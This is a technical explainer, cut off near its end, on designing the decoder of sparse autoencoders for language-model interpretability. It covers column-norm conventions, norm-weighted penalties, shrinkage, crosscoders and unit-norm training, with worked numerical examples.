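# Choosing the decoder of a sparse autoencoder: tied weights, bias terms and column norms

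## What the decoder does in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. Its encoder turns each vector of activity into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original vector by adding up learned directions, one for each nonzero number. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, treat these directions as candidates for the concepts that the larger network represents.

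### Activations and the directions inside them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model represents each token as a list of $n$ numbers called an activation vector, where $n$ ranges from a few hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones. Researchers usually take this vector from the residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds its output, or from inside an MLP layer, a block of simple units called neurons.

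Most neurons do not stand for a single concept. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation combines two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out as the basis for its work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a meaningful property of its input, called a feature, as a direction in activation space. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. At most $n$ directions in an $n$-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can fit if they are allowed to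 overlap slightly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension and still allow a linear readout, as long as only a few features are active at once. That condition seems reasonable for text, since any one passage involves only a tiny fraction of what a model knows about.

Toy networks develop superposition in training, and measurements in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) suggest a strong form of it in real language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes it as a hypothesis for large language models. Sparse autoencoders do not strictly depend on the hypothesis being true. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even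 if it missed part of the model's computation.

Finding the directions from a large sample of activation vectors is called dictionary learning. Each vector supplies only $n$ numbers, and there are far more than $n$ unknown feature amounts. Sparsity makes the problem solvable in principle, because few combinations fit if nearly all the amounts are zero. Solving it exactly is still computationally intractable in general, and Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder as an approximation, partly because it can be trained on billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot access.

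### The two equations and the loss

The autoencoder computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

| Symbol | Shape | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $n$ | the activation vector from the language model |
| $W_{\text{enc}}$ | $m \times n$ | encoder matrix, one row per latent |
| $b_{\text{enc}}$ | $m$ | encoder bias, one number per latent |
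| $\sigma$ | | activation function, which sets most entries to zero |
| $f$ | $m$ | the code: the activations of all $m$ latents |
| $W_{\text{dec}}$ | $n \times m$ | decoder matrix, one column per latent |
| $b_{\text{dec}}$ | $n$ | decoder bias, added to every reconstruction |
| $\hat{x}$ | $n$ | the reconstruction of $x$ |

A latent is one hidden unit of the autoencoder. Many papers also call it a feature, which blurs the difference between the unit and the property of the text it is supposed to track. The number of latents $m$ is normally much larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. The largest autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

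If $d_i$ stands for column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder's equation becomes a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i .$$

Inactive latents contribute nothing, so the reconstruction for one token is the sum of the bias and a few dozen or a few hundred scaled decoder columns. The full set of columns is called the dictionary.

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to reduce a loss with two parts,

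$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

where the first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, $S$ is some cost on codes that are not sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of sparsity against accuracy. The two pull against each other. With a dictionary of fixed size, a sparser code generally means a worse reconstruction.

A dictionary of two columns in two dimensions is small enough to work by hand. Take

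$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8).$$

Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. (A real dictionary has more columns than dimensions. This one does not, but its columns overlap, and the overlap causes most of the trouble.) Set the decoder bias to zero and let the activation be $x = (2.6,\ 0.8)$. Only $d_2$ has anything in the second coordinate, so its latent must supply all of the 0.8, which gives $f_2 = 1$. That uses up 0.6 of the first coordinate and leaves 2 for $d_1$. The code is $f = (2,\ 1)$, and the decoder returns

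$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1,\ 0) + 1\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8),$$

an exact reconstruction. Dropping the second latent to save on sparsity would leave $(2,\ 0)$ and a squared error of 1. The dot product of $x$ with $d_1$, incidentally, is 2.6 and not 2, because $d_2$ points partly the same way; this false response is called crosstalk.

### Activation functions

The earliest sparse autoencoders for language models used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU alone does not make a code very sparse, so the loss includes an L1 penalty, $S(f) = \sum_i f_i$. Ideally the loss would penalise the number of active latents, but that count provides no gradient to train on.

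The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. It increases with the size of an activation, not just its presence, so training settles on activations that are too small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the simplest case, a single latent whose correct activation is 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when the activation is one half. Activations also shrink in the two-column dictionary. With $\lambda = 0.32$, the code with the lowest loss for $(2.6,\ 0.8)$ is $(1.9,\ 0.9)$, not $(2,\ 1)$. The squared error rises from 0 to 0.032, but the penalty falls from 0.96 to 0.896, so the total is lower. Both latents are still active, so the code is less accurate but no sparser.

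Later designs try to get sparsity without this drawback. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity term. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relax the fixed quota of active latents per input by keeping the largest activations across a whole batch, $k$ per input on average. After training, they replace this rule with a single threshold, so the code for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch. Their autoencoder used one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

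JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. It sets inputs below the threshold to zero and passes inputs above it through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains JumpReLU autoencoders by directly penalizing the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient for the thresholds.

### Measures of a trained autoencoder

Mean squared error is the squared length of $x - \hat{x}$ averaged over a dataset. Some papers also average over the $n$ coordinates, which changes the effect of a given $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues divide the mean squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than that constant prediction. One minus this ratio is the share of variance explained, which was at least 65% for each of the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues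 trained.

L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. In the worked example it is 2.

A reconstruction can be close in distance and still miss something the language model depends on. To test for that, researchers splice the autoencoder into the model: they replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, define the loss recovered as

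$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the cross-entropy loss of the intact model (its average penalty for poor next-token predictions), $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.5 and 13.0. The score is then 95%.

A high score on this measure overstates the quality of the reconstruction, because wiping out the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Many papers therefore report the increase in loss, $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$, instead of or alongside the ratio.

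Dead latents are latents that have stopped activating over a long stretch of data, commonly 10 million tokens. They use memory and computation but contribute nothing. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of latents were dead in their autoencoder with one million latents, 35% in the one with four million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead in runs without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

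None of these numbers measures whether a latent means anything. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct every point perfectly by giving each its own column, but would explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient.

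### Detecting a feature and writing it back

Row $i$ of the encoder, with its bias and the activation function, determines whether latent $i$ is active on an input and how strongly. The decoder then multiplies this activation, $f_i$, by $d_i$ and adds the result to the reconstruction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes the encoder as reading from the residual stream and the decoder as writing into it.

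The best direction for detecting a feature may differ from the best direction for reconstructing it. The encoder row has to ignore other features that point in similar directions, so it works better if it leans away from them, but a decoder column that leaned away would reconstruct its own feature badly. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights. He interpreted the gap this way, with the decoder approximating the "true" feature direction regardless of interference. His result comes from one small model, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) offers some support, although its aim is to eliminate the decoder. In the conventional autoencoder it uses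 for comparison, the encoder weights look largely unstructured and the structure is in the decoder.

People who want to know what a latent stands for usually start with its decoder column, because the latent contributes to the reconstruction only through this vector in the language model's activation space. Raising $f_i$ by 1 moves $\hat{x}$ by exactly $d_i$, regardless of the other latents' values. Bricken and colleagues multiplied columns by the model's output weights to see which tokens each latent makes more likely. For one latent that responds to Arabic script, the tokens were mostly pieces of Arabic characters. They also used the columns to draw maps of the dictionary in which related latents lie close together. To test whether the latent mattered to the model, they subtracted $f_i d_i$ from the activation and found that this worsened the model's predictions for Arabic text. Adding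 a multiple of the column instead pushes the model towards the feature, a technique called steering. More recent work such as *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses decoder directions both to intervene on a model and to generate written explanations of latents.

A decoder column does not show which inputs activate its latent. Identifying them requires the encoder or examples of text on which the latent is active, so *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* treats the encoder and decoder vectors as a pair.

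### Three decisions

The equations leave three choices open. The first is the length of the decoder's columns. Lengthening a column and shrinking its activation in proportion gives the same reconstruction, so training can reduce an L1 penalty on the activations without making them sparser. The second is whether the encoder has its own weights or is tied to the decoder, with $W_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top$. The third is which bias terms to include, and in particular whether to subtract a vector from $x$ before encoding it.

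Well-known autoencoders differ on these points, even within Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues held every column at length 1 and subtracted the decoder bias from the input. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary, multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its column, and encoded the input without subtracting anything. Neither group tied the encoder to the decoder. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and ask researchers to record how they normalise the decoder, because it changes the scale of the activations. For example, in the two-column dictionary, stretching $d_1$ to $(2,\ 0)$ changes the code from $(2,\ 1)$ to $(1,\ 1)$ without changing the reconstruction.

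## Fixing the length of the decoder columns

A latent affects the reconstruction only through the product $f_i d_i$, and many different pairs have the same product. For any positive number $c$,

$$\frac{f_i}{c}\,(c\,d_i) = f_i\,d_i .$$

A ReLU encoder can exactly offset a longer decoder column with smaller activations. Let $w_i$ be row $i$ of the encoder matrix and $b_i$ that latent's encoder bias, and suppose the latent's decoder column is multiplied by $c > 1$. Dividing $w_i$ and $b_i$ by $c$ divides the activation by $c$ on every input, because $\text{ReLU}(z/c) = \text{ReLU}(z)/c$. The same latents stay active and the reconstruction does not change, but the latent's contribution to the L1 penalty falls by a factor of $c$.

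Here is the effect on the two-column dictionary, with the input $(2.6,\ 0.8)$ and $\lambda = 0.32$ as before:

| $c$ | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Code | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 1) | 0.96 |
| 10 | (10, 0) | (6, 8) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.096 |
| 1000 | (1000, 0) | (600, 800) | (0.002, 0.001) | 0.00096 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly with two active latents. Stretching every column by $c$ has the same effect as replacing $\lambda$ with $\lambda/c$, so a larger $c$ always lowers the loss, and the loss has no minimum. The coefficient $\lambda$ therefore no longer determines the strength of the sparsity penalty, and as $c$ grows, the penalty on a dense code becomes almost as small as the penalty on a sparse one.

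Gradient descent does drift in this direction, though slowly. Suppose the training steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion. The reconstruction error depends on the product $f_i d_i$, so it changes the squared length of the column and the squared size of the encoder weights at the same rate. The L1 penalty acts on the encoder alone. Subtracting one rate from the other leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\lVert d_i\rVert^2 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2 - b_i^2\right) = 2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f_i],$$

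where $\mathbb{E}[f_i]$ is the latent's average activation. The right-hand side is positive for as long as the latent is ever active, so the column keeps gaining length relative to the encoder. Its activations shrink as it grows, which slows the growth to roughly the cube root of training time but never ends it. The effective price of sparsity would then depend on how long the run lasted. (Practical training uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients, so the exact rate does not carry over.)

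### Unit-norm columns and the norm-weighted penalty

Bricken and colleagues removed the ambiguity in October 2023 by making every $d_i$ a unit vector, which leaves $c = 1$ as the only option. The constraint also makes $f_i$ the distance by which the latent moves the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues followed the same rule in the conference version of *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, and gave the scale ambiguity as the reason. They also mention a looser version, suggested by Anthropic, which allows columns of length 1 or less. Under an L1 penalty, every useful column grows to the limit, so a column that stays short probably contributes little. They expected the looser version to have no systematic effect on performance and kept the exact constraint for simplicity.

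The other remedy comes from the April instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes. It lets the columns take any length and changes the penalty instead:

$$S(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2 .$$

Stretching a column by $c$ now multiplies one factor by $c$ and divides the other by $c$, so the penalty doesn't change. In the second row of the table it is $0.32 \times (0.2 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 10) = 0.96$, the same as in the first. Rajamanoharan and colleagues named this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty in their work on JumpReLU. It also stops the drift, because it shortens the column as well as shrinking the encoder weights. The two effects cancel, and the right-hand side of the equation above becomes zero. Columns can still change length during training, but no steady force lengthens them.

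Anthropic's researchers believed this was the most important change they had made since *Towards Monosemanticity*. With large dictionaries, their earlier setup often produced higher loss, many dead latents, or many nearly identical ones. With the new setup, they trained autoencoders with several million latents, and the loss fell consistently as the dictionary grew. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training.

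The new recipe differed from the old one in several other ways, however. It dropped the pre-encoder bias and resampling, the periodic re-initialisation of dead latents, and it initialised the encoder as the decoder's transpose. The researchers warned that they had not removed each change in turn to measure its effect, and that they had aimed only at a lower training loss. Free columns do not prevent dead latents on their own. Templeton and colleagues used the same penalty a month later, and many latents still died in their larger dictionaries.

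### Why the two conventions reach the same losses

With a ReLU encoder and untied weights, neither convention can achieve a loss that the other cannot. To see this, take any autoencoder with free columns and write $\ell_i$ for the length of column $i$. Define a second autoencoder by

$$w_i' = \ell_i\,w_i, \qquad b_i' = \ell_i\,b_i, \qquad d_i' = \frac{d_i}{\ell_i},$$

and keep the decoder bias. Its columns have length 1. Its activations are $f_i' = \ell_i f_i$, because ReLU passes positive factors through, and so every product $f_i' d_i'$ equals the old $f_i d_i$. The reconstruction is identical. The plain L1 penalty on the new code is $\sum_i \ell_i f_i$, which is exactly the norm-weighted penalty on the old one. Both terms of the loss therefore agree on every input. This rewriting is called folding, and the next section covers its practical side.

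The reverse direction is immediate because a unit-norm autoencoder is already an autoencoder with free columns, and the two penalties are equal for it. The only remaining case is a column of length zero. It contributes nothing to the reconstruction or to the norm-weighted penalty, so a unit-norm autoencoder can match it with any unit-norm column and an encoder row that never activates.

The two conventions thus have the same lowest possible loss and the same best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. If one gives better results, it must be because gradient descent finds a better solution with it, or finds one sooner.

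Anthropic did not explain why the change helped, but one conjecture is that Adam can turn short columns faster. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. At Anthropic's suggested rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a column with 512 entries moves by about $5 \times 10^{-5} \times \sqrt{512} \approx 0.001$ per step. That turns a column of length 1 by at most 0.001 radians, but a column of length 0.1 by up to 0.01. Anthropic recommended starting columns at a length of about 0.1, so they could change direction about ten times faster early in training, then turn more slowly as they grew. Starting with short columns may also help because they add less error to the reconstruction while they still point in the wrong direction.

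The equivalence does not hold when the encoder is tied to the decoder. Folding multiplies the encoder row by $\ell_i$ and divides the column by $\ell_i$, so the two remain equal only if $\ell_i = 1$. A tied latent with no bias and a column of length $\ell$ returns $\ell^2$ times the component of its input along its direction, so the column's length affects the autoencoder's output.

### Evidence from training runs

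The cleanest test used JumpReLU autoencoders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained them on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, with unit-norm columns. They later repeated the training without the constraint and got the same reconstruction quality at each level of sparsity, though they noted that they had not fully explored the other consequences of removing it. The result fits the algebra, but it is weak evidence about plain ReLU autoencoders, because the JumpReLU loss counts active latents and has no L1 term that longer columns could reduce.

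The same researchers also tried the norm-weighted penalty on gated autoencoders. The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same, but they no longer needed resampling to avoid dead latents. With the original loss, about 40% of latents had died at one of the three layers despite resampling.

That comparison changed both the penalty and the treatment of the decoder. Training a gated autoencoder involves an auxiliary reconstruction, described below, which originally used a frozen copy of the decoder. For the new penalty, the researchers unfroze the decoder. They probably had to, because a norm-weighted penalty shortens the columns and the auxiliary reconstruction has to counteract this. In the earlier gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that unfreezing the decoder on its own made results worse on a small one-layer model. The curves could therefore have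 stayed the same because a gain from the new penalty offset a loss from the unfreezing.

Anthropic reported its improvement for the plain ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, but none of these works tests the rule for column length on its own in that setting. Anthropic's claim rests on the judgement of people who trained many such autoencoders. Their judgement deserves some weight, but the penalty and the initialisation changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

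### Column length under other sparsity rules

TopK has no sparsity penalty for longer columns to reduce, but column length can still change the result because TopK ranks latents by activation. In the two-column dictionary with activations $(2,\ 1)$, keeping only the larger activation selects the first latent and gives a squared error of 1, as before. If $d_1$ is stretched to $(4,\ 0)$ and its activation shrinks to 0.5, TopK selects the second latent instead, the reconstruction becomes $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, and the error rises to 4. Folding after training would change the ranking in the same way unless the ranking used $f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$ from the start. Unit-norm columns make the two rankings identical. When Anthropic compared TopK, gated and standard autoencoders in June 2024, it left the column lengths unconstrained in the gated autoencoders but not in the TopK ones.

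In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the column norms can be folded into the encoder as long as the threshold is scaled too. The penalty on the number of active latents does not depend on scale, but the approximate gradient that trains the thresholds does. This gradient uses only inputs whose pre-activation (the encoder's output before the activation function) lies within a narrow window around the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set the window's width to 0.001 for activation vectors with a mean squared length of 1. If a column grows tenfold and its activations shrink to match, the same window covers ten times as much of their range, which makes the estimate less noisy but more biased. Unit-norm columns keep the window's width meaningful across latents, which is a reason to retain the constraint even when the loss does not require it.

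Anthropic's later recipe kept the columns free. The January instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines a JumpReLU encoder with the penalty

$$\lambda_S\sum_i \tanh\left(4\,f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2\right).$$

The hyperbolic tangent rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1, so the sum comes close to counting the active latents. The tangent is 0.38 for a latent that contributes 0.1 to the reconstruction, 0.999 for one that contributes 1, and hardly any higher for one that contributes 2. The column length has to be inside the function. Otherwise, multiplying the columns of the two-column dictionary by 100 and dividing the code $(2,\ 1)$ by 100 would reduce the sum from about 2 to 0.12 without changing the reconstruction. The recipe also adds a small loss on inactive latents, weighted by column length. Its developers found this loss extremely helpful against dead latents, though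 they had not extensively ablated this setup either.

Gated autoencoders also have the scale problem. Their encoder has a gate, which determines whether a latent is active, and a magnitude path, which determines how strongly. The two share the same directions. The L1 penalty applies to the gate's positive pre-activations, and shrinking these by the same factor would reduce the penalty to almost nothing without changing which latents are active. The auxiliary reconstruction prevents them from shrinking on their own, because the decoder must rebuild the input from them, but longer decoder columns could compensate for smaller pre-activations. A gated autoencoder therefore needs unit-norm columns or a norm-weighted penalty as much as a plain one does.

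### Shrinkage

Fixing the scale restores the force of the L1 penalty, including its bias towards small activations. Suppose a feature contributes 2 to the input along a unit column, and the penalty coefficient is 1. If the latent's activation is $a$, the loss is

$$(2 - a)^2 + a .$$

The loss $(2-a)^2 + a$ has derivative $-2(2-a) + 1$, which is zero at $a = 1.5$. The loss there is $0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75$, while the accurate answer, $a = 2$, has a loss of 2.

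For a feature of strength $g$ and a coefficient $\lambda$, the same calculation gives

$$a = g - \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

or zero if $g$ is less than $\lambda/2$. The penalty subtracts a constant amount, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 10 loses only 5%, while a feature of strength 0.4 disappears.

Overlapping columns change the amount. If the set of active latents stays the same, the best code is

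$$f = f^{*} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(D^\top D)^{-1}\mathbf{1},$$

where $D$ holds the active columns, $f^{*}$ is the code that fits best without a penalty, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. For perpendicular columns of length 1 this reduces to the previous formula. The columns of the two-column dictionary have a dot product of 0.6, so with $\lambda = 0.32$ each activation drops by $0.16/1.6 = 0.1$ and not by 0.16. This is where the code $(1.9,\ 0.9)$ in the first section came from.

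Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the one-feature result and looked for the effect in Pythia-70m, a small open language model. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 unit-norm columns on the output of each of its six layers. Their loss divides the squared error by the dimension of the activation vector, 512, which raises the constant to $\lambda \times 512/2$. With their coefficient of 0.002, each feature's activation should shrink by 0.512, and any feature weaker than that should vanish. The reconstructions averaged between 84% and 89% of the length of the original activations in the first five layers, and 99.5% in the last.

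A short reconstruction is not proof of shrinkage, though. Suppose the two-column dictionary may use only its first latent, with no penalty. The best fit to $(2.6,\ 0.8)$ is then $(2.6,\ 0)$, whose length is 96% of the original. Nothing has suppressed the activation; the reconstruction is short because part of the input is missing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a measure that separates the two causes:

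$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{x}\cdot x\right]} .$$

Dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ gives the lowest squared error that rescaling alone can achieve. A value below 1 means that enlarging the reconstructions would reduce the error. In the example with a missing latent, $\gamma$ is exactly 1, and for the shrunken code $(1.9,\ 0.9)$ it is about 0.94. The paper's standard autoencoders had values below 1, which fell further as the penalty coefficient rose.

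### Whether the unit-norm constraint causes shrinkage

Some accounts attribute shrinkage to the unit-norm constraint as well as the penalty. If the encoder outputs 1.5 instead of 2, a decoder column of length 4/3 would restore the full contribution, but the constraint fixes the length at 1. Removing the constraint would therefore seem to solve the problem.

Whether freeing the column lengths affects shrinkage depends on the penalty used with them. Let the activation be $f$ and the column length $\ell$, so that the contribution is $a = f\ell$. The norm-weighted penalty is also $a$, so the loss is $(2-a)^2 + a$, as before, and its minimum is still at $a = 1.5$. With this penalty, freeing the columns has no effect on shrinkage, as the equivalence between the two conventions implies.

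With the plain L1 penalty, the loss becomes $(2-a)^2 + a/\ell$, which is lowest at

$$a = 2 - \frac{1}{2\ell}.$$

A column of length 10 raises the contribution to 1.95, and longer columns bring it closer to 2. Shrinkage fades only because the penalty weakens, and the pressure towards sparsity fades too. The constraint causes shrinkage only by keeping the penalty in force.

Wright and Sharkey's experiments support the same conclusion. They took their trained autoencoders, inserted a learned scaling factor for each latent between encoder and decoder, and continued training without the sparsity penalty. A scaling factor has the same effect as a longer column. They froze the encoder because versions that retrained it lost most of their sparsity. Training the scaling factors alone reduced the squared error by 6% and undid 16% of the damage to the language model's predictions. Retraining the decoder's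 columns and bias as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. Continuing the original training for the same number of tokens brought almost no improvement.

Retraining the decoder also made the reconstructions longer. In the first five layers, it closed between 45% and 80% of the gap in length between reconstruction and input. The rest of the gap is probably due to content that the frozen encoder did not detect.

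The one-feature formula predicts that the correction a latent needs depends on how strong its feature is, not on how often the feature occurs. This was only partly true in the most closely analysed layer. Weak features did need larger corrections, but so did frequent ones, and the correlation with frequency (0.79) was slightly stronger than the one with strength (−0.71). Single isolated features are too simple a model of a real dictionary. The sparsity penalty remains the best explanation of the overall effect, but it does not explain the whole pattern.

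Correcting the magnitudes also doesn't undo all the harm. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard autoencoder and learned only a rescaling and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to a gated autoencoder with a dictionary of the same size. Most of the gated autoencoder's advantage came from better encoder and decoder directions, which adjusting lengths cannot change.

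### How gating, thresholds and TopK remove it

In a ReLU encoder, a latent's pre-activation determines both whether the latent is active and how much it contributes. For example, a latent might have a pre-activation of 2 when its feature is present and, because of crosstalk, anywhere up to 0.5 when it is absent. To remove the false responses, a ReLU latent has to lower its encoder bias by 0.5, which also reduces the true response to 1.5. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 removes the same responses and still returns 2. Its penalty is the same at 1.5 as at 2, so the penalty does not favor the smaller value during training.

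Gated autoencoders apply the L1 penalty only to the gate. The gate's pre-activations may well be too small, but they only determine whether a latent is active, and the magnitude path is trained only on the reconstruction error. The frozen copy of the decoder keeps the gate's shrinkage from affecting the columns. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured $\gamma$ close to 1 for gated autoencoders on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B. TopK autoencoders don't need this arrangement because, as Anthropic explained in its comparison, they have no L1 penalty to make smaller activations optimal.

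The tanh penalty works in a similar way, since it is nearly flat for strong activations, but removing shrinkage can have side effects. The February 2024 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reported that an early version of the penalty recovered more of the language model's performance at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but produced latents that were much harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers traced the problem to latents that were active very often, some of them on more than 10% of inputs, and set the approach aside.

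In a June comparison, Anthropic found that TopK also produced more high-frequency latents than the standard design. At low L0, though, these latents seemed reasonably interpretable, and blind ratings of 100 latents showed no clear difference between the methods. The researchers concluded that the tanh results might have been less of a problem than they had thought, at least for large and very sparse dictionaries.

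### Relative column length in crosscoders

In an ordinary autoencoder, the length of a single free column means nothing by itself, because folding can move it into the encoder. Crosscoders are different. A crosscoder has one code but several decoders, each of which reconstructs the activations of a different layer or a different model. For two models $A$ and $B$,

$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_i f_i\,d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i\,d_i^B .$$

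Each latent now has two columns but still only one activation. Rescaling the activation changes both columns by the same factor, so the ratio of their lengths survives any folding. A convenient way to express it is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

A value of $\rho_i$ near 0 suggests that only model $A$ uses the latent, a value near 1 suggests that only $B$ does, and a value near one half suggests that both do. If $A$ is a base model and $B$ is the same model after further training, latents with $\rho_i$ near 1 are candidates for what the training added. Setting both columns to length 1 would remove this information, so crosscoders need either columns of unconstrained length or a constraint on the two lengths combined.

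But the sparsity penalty can distort the ratio. A natural extension of the norm-weighted penalty is $\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\right)$. Suppose a feature has strength 2 in model $A$ and strength 0.4 in model $B$, with $\lambda = 1$. The penalty reduces each contribution separately by up to one half, so model $A$'s falls to 1.5 and model $B$'s falls to zero. The true value of $\rho_i$ is $0.4/2.4$, or about 0.17, but the trained crosscoder gives 0, which makes a shared feature look exclusive to $A$.

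A different distortion can affect features that are equally strong in both models. A shared latent that contributes 1.5 to each model has a penalty of 3. Two latents, one writing only to $A$ and the other only to $B$, together have a penalty of $1.5 + 1.5 = 3$. The reconstructions are also the same, so the loss does not favour the shared latent over the pair. Training may produce the pair, and each latent would then look like a concept that the other model lacks.

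Both problems come from adding the two lengths. Penalising the length of the joint column, $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^A\rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^B\rVert^2}$, instead shrinks both contributions in the first example by the same proportion, which preserves their ratio. In the second example, the penalty is about 2.1 for the shared latent, compared with 3 for the pair. TopK and BatchTopK avoid the shrinkage altogether and also favour sharing, because one active latent uses less of the quota than two.

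To check an existing crosscoder, one can use a refit like Wright and Sharkey's, holding the code fixed and fitting each latent's contribution to each model again without the penalty. In the first example, the refit would restore the 0.4 for model $B$ and show that the latent is shared. The split pair is harder to detect this way if both latents are active on the same inputs, because each model's activations are already accounted for by one of the latents. It would be more informative to compare when the two latents are active and, if both models use the same coordinates, which way their columns point.

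## Training with unit-norm columns and converting between conventions

Standard optimisers change every weight freely, so keeping the decoder columns at length 1 takes extra work at each training step. For a column $d_i$ that starts the step at length 1, the order is:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the column.
2. Remove the part of the gradient parallel to the column, which leaves $g_i^{\perp} = g_i - (g_i\cdot d_i)\,d_i$.
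3. Pass $g_i^{\perp}$ to the optimiser, usually Adam, and take the step.
4. Divide the column by its new length.

The part of the gradient parallel to a decoder column would only change the column's length, while the perpendicular part turns it. Removing the parallel part is called gradient projection.

For the column $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and the gradient $(1,\ 0)$, the dot product is 0.6. The part of the gradient parallel to the column is therefore $0.6 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.36,\ 0.48)$, and subtracting it from the gradient leaves $(0.64,\ -0.48)$. A plain gradient descent step with this projected gradient and a step size of 0.1 moves the column to $(0.536,\ 0.848)$, whose length is about 1.003. Dividing by that length gives $(0.534,\ 0.845)$.

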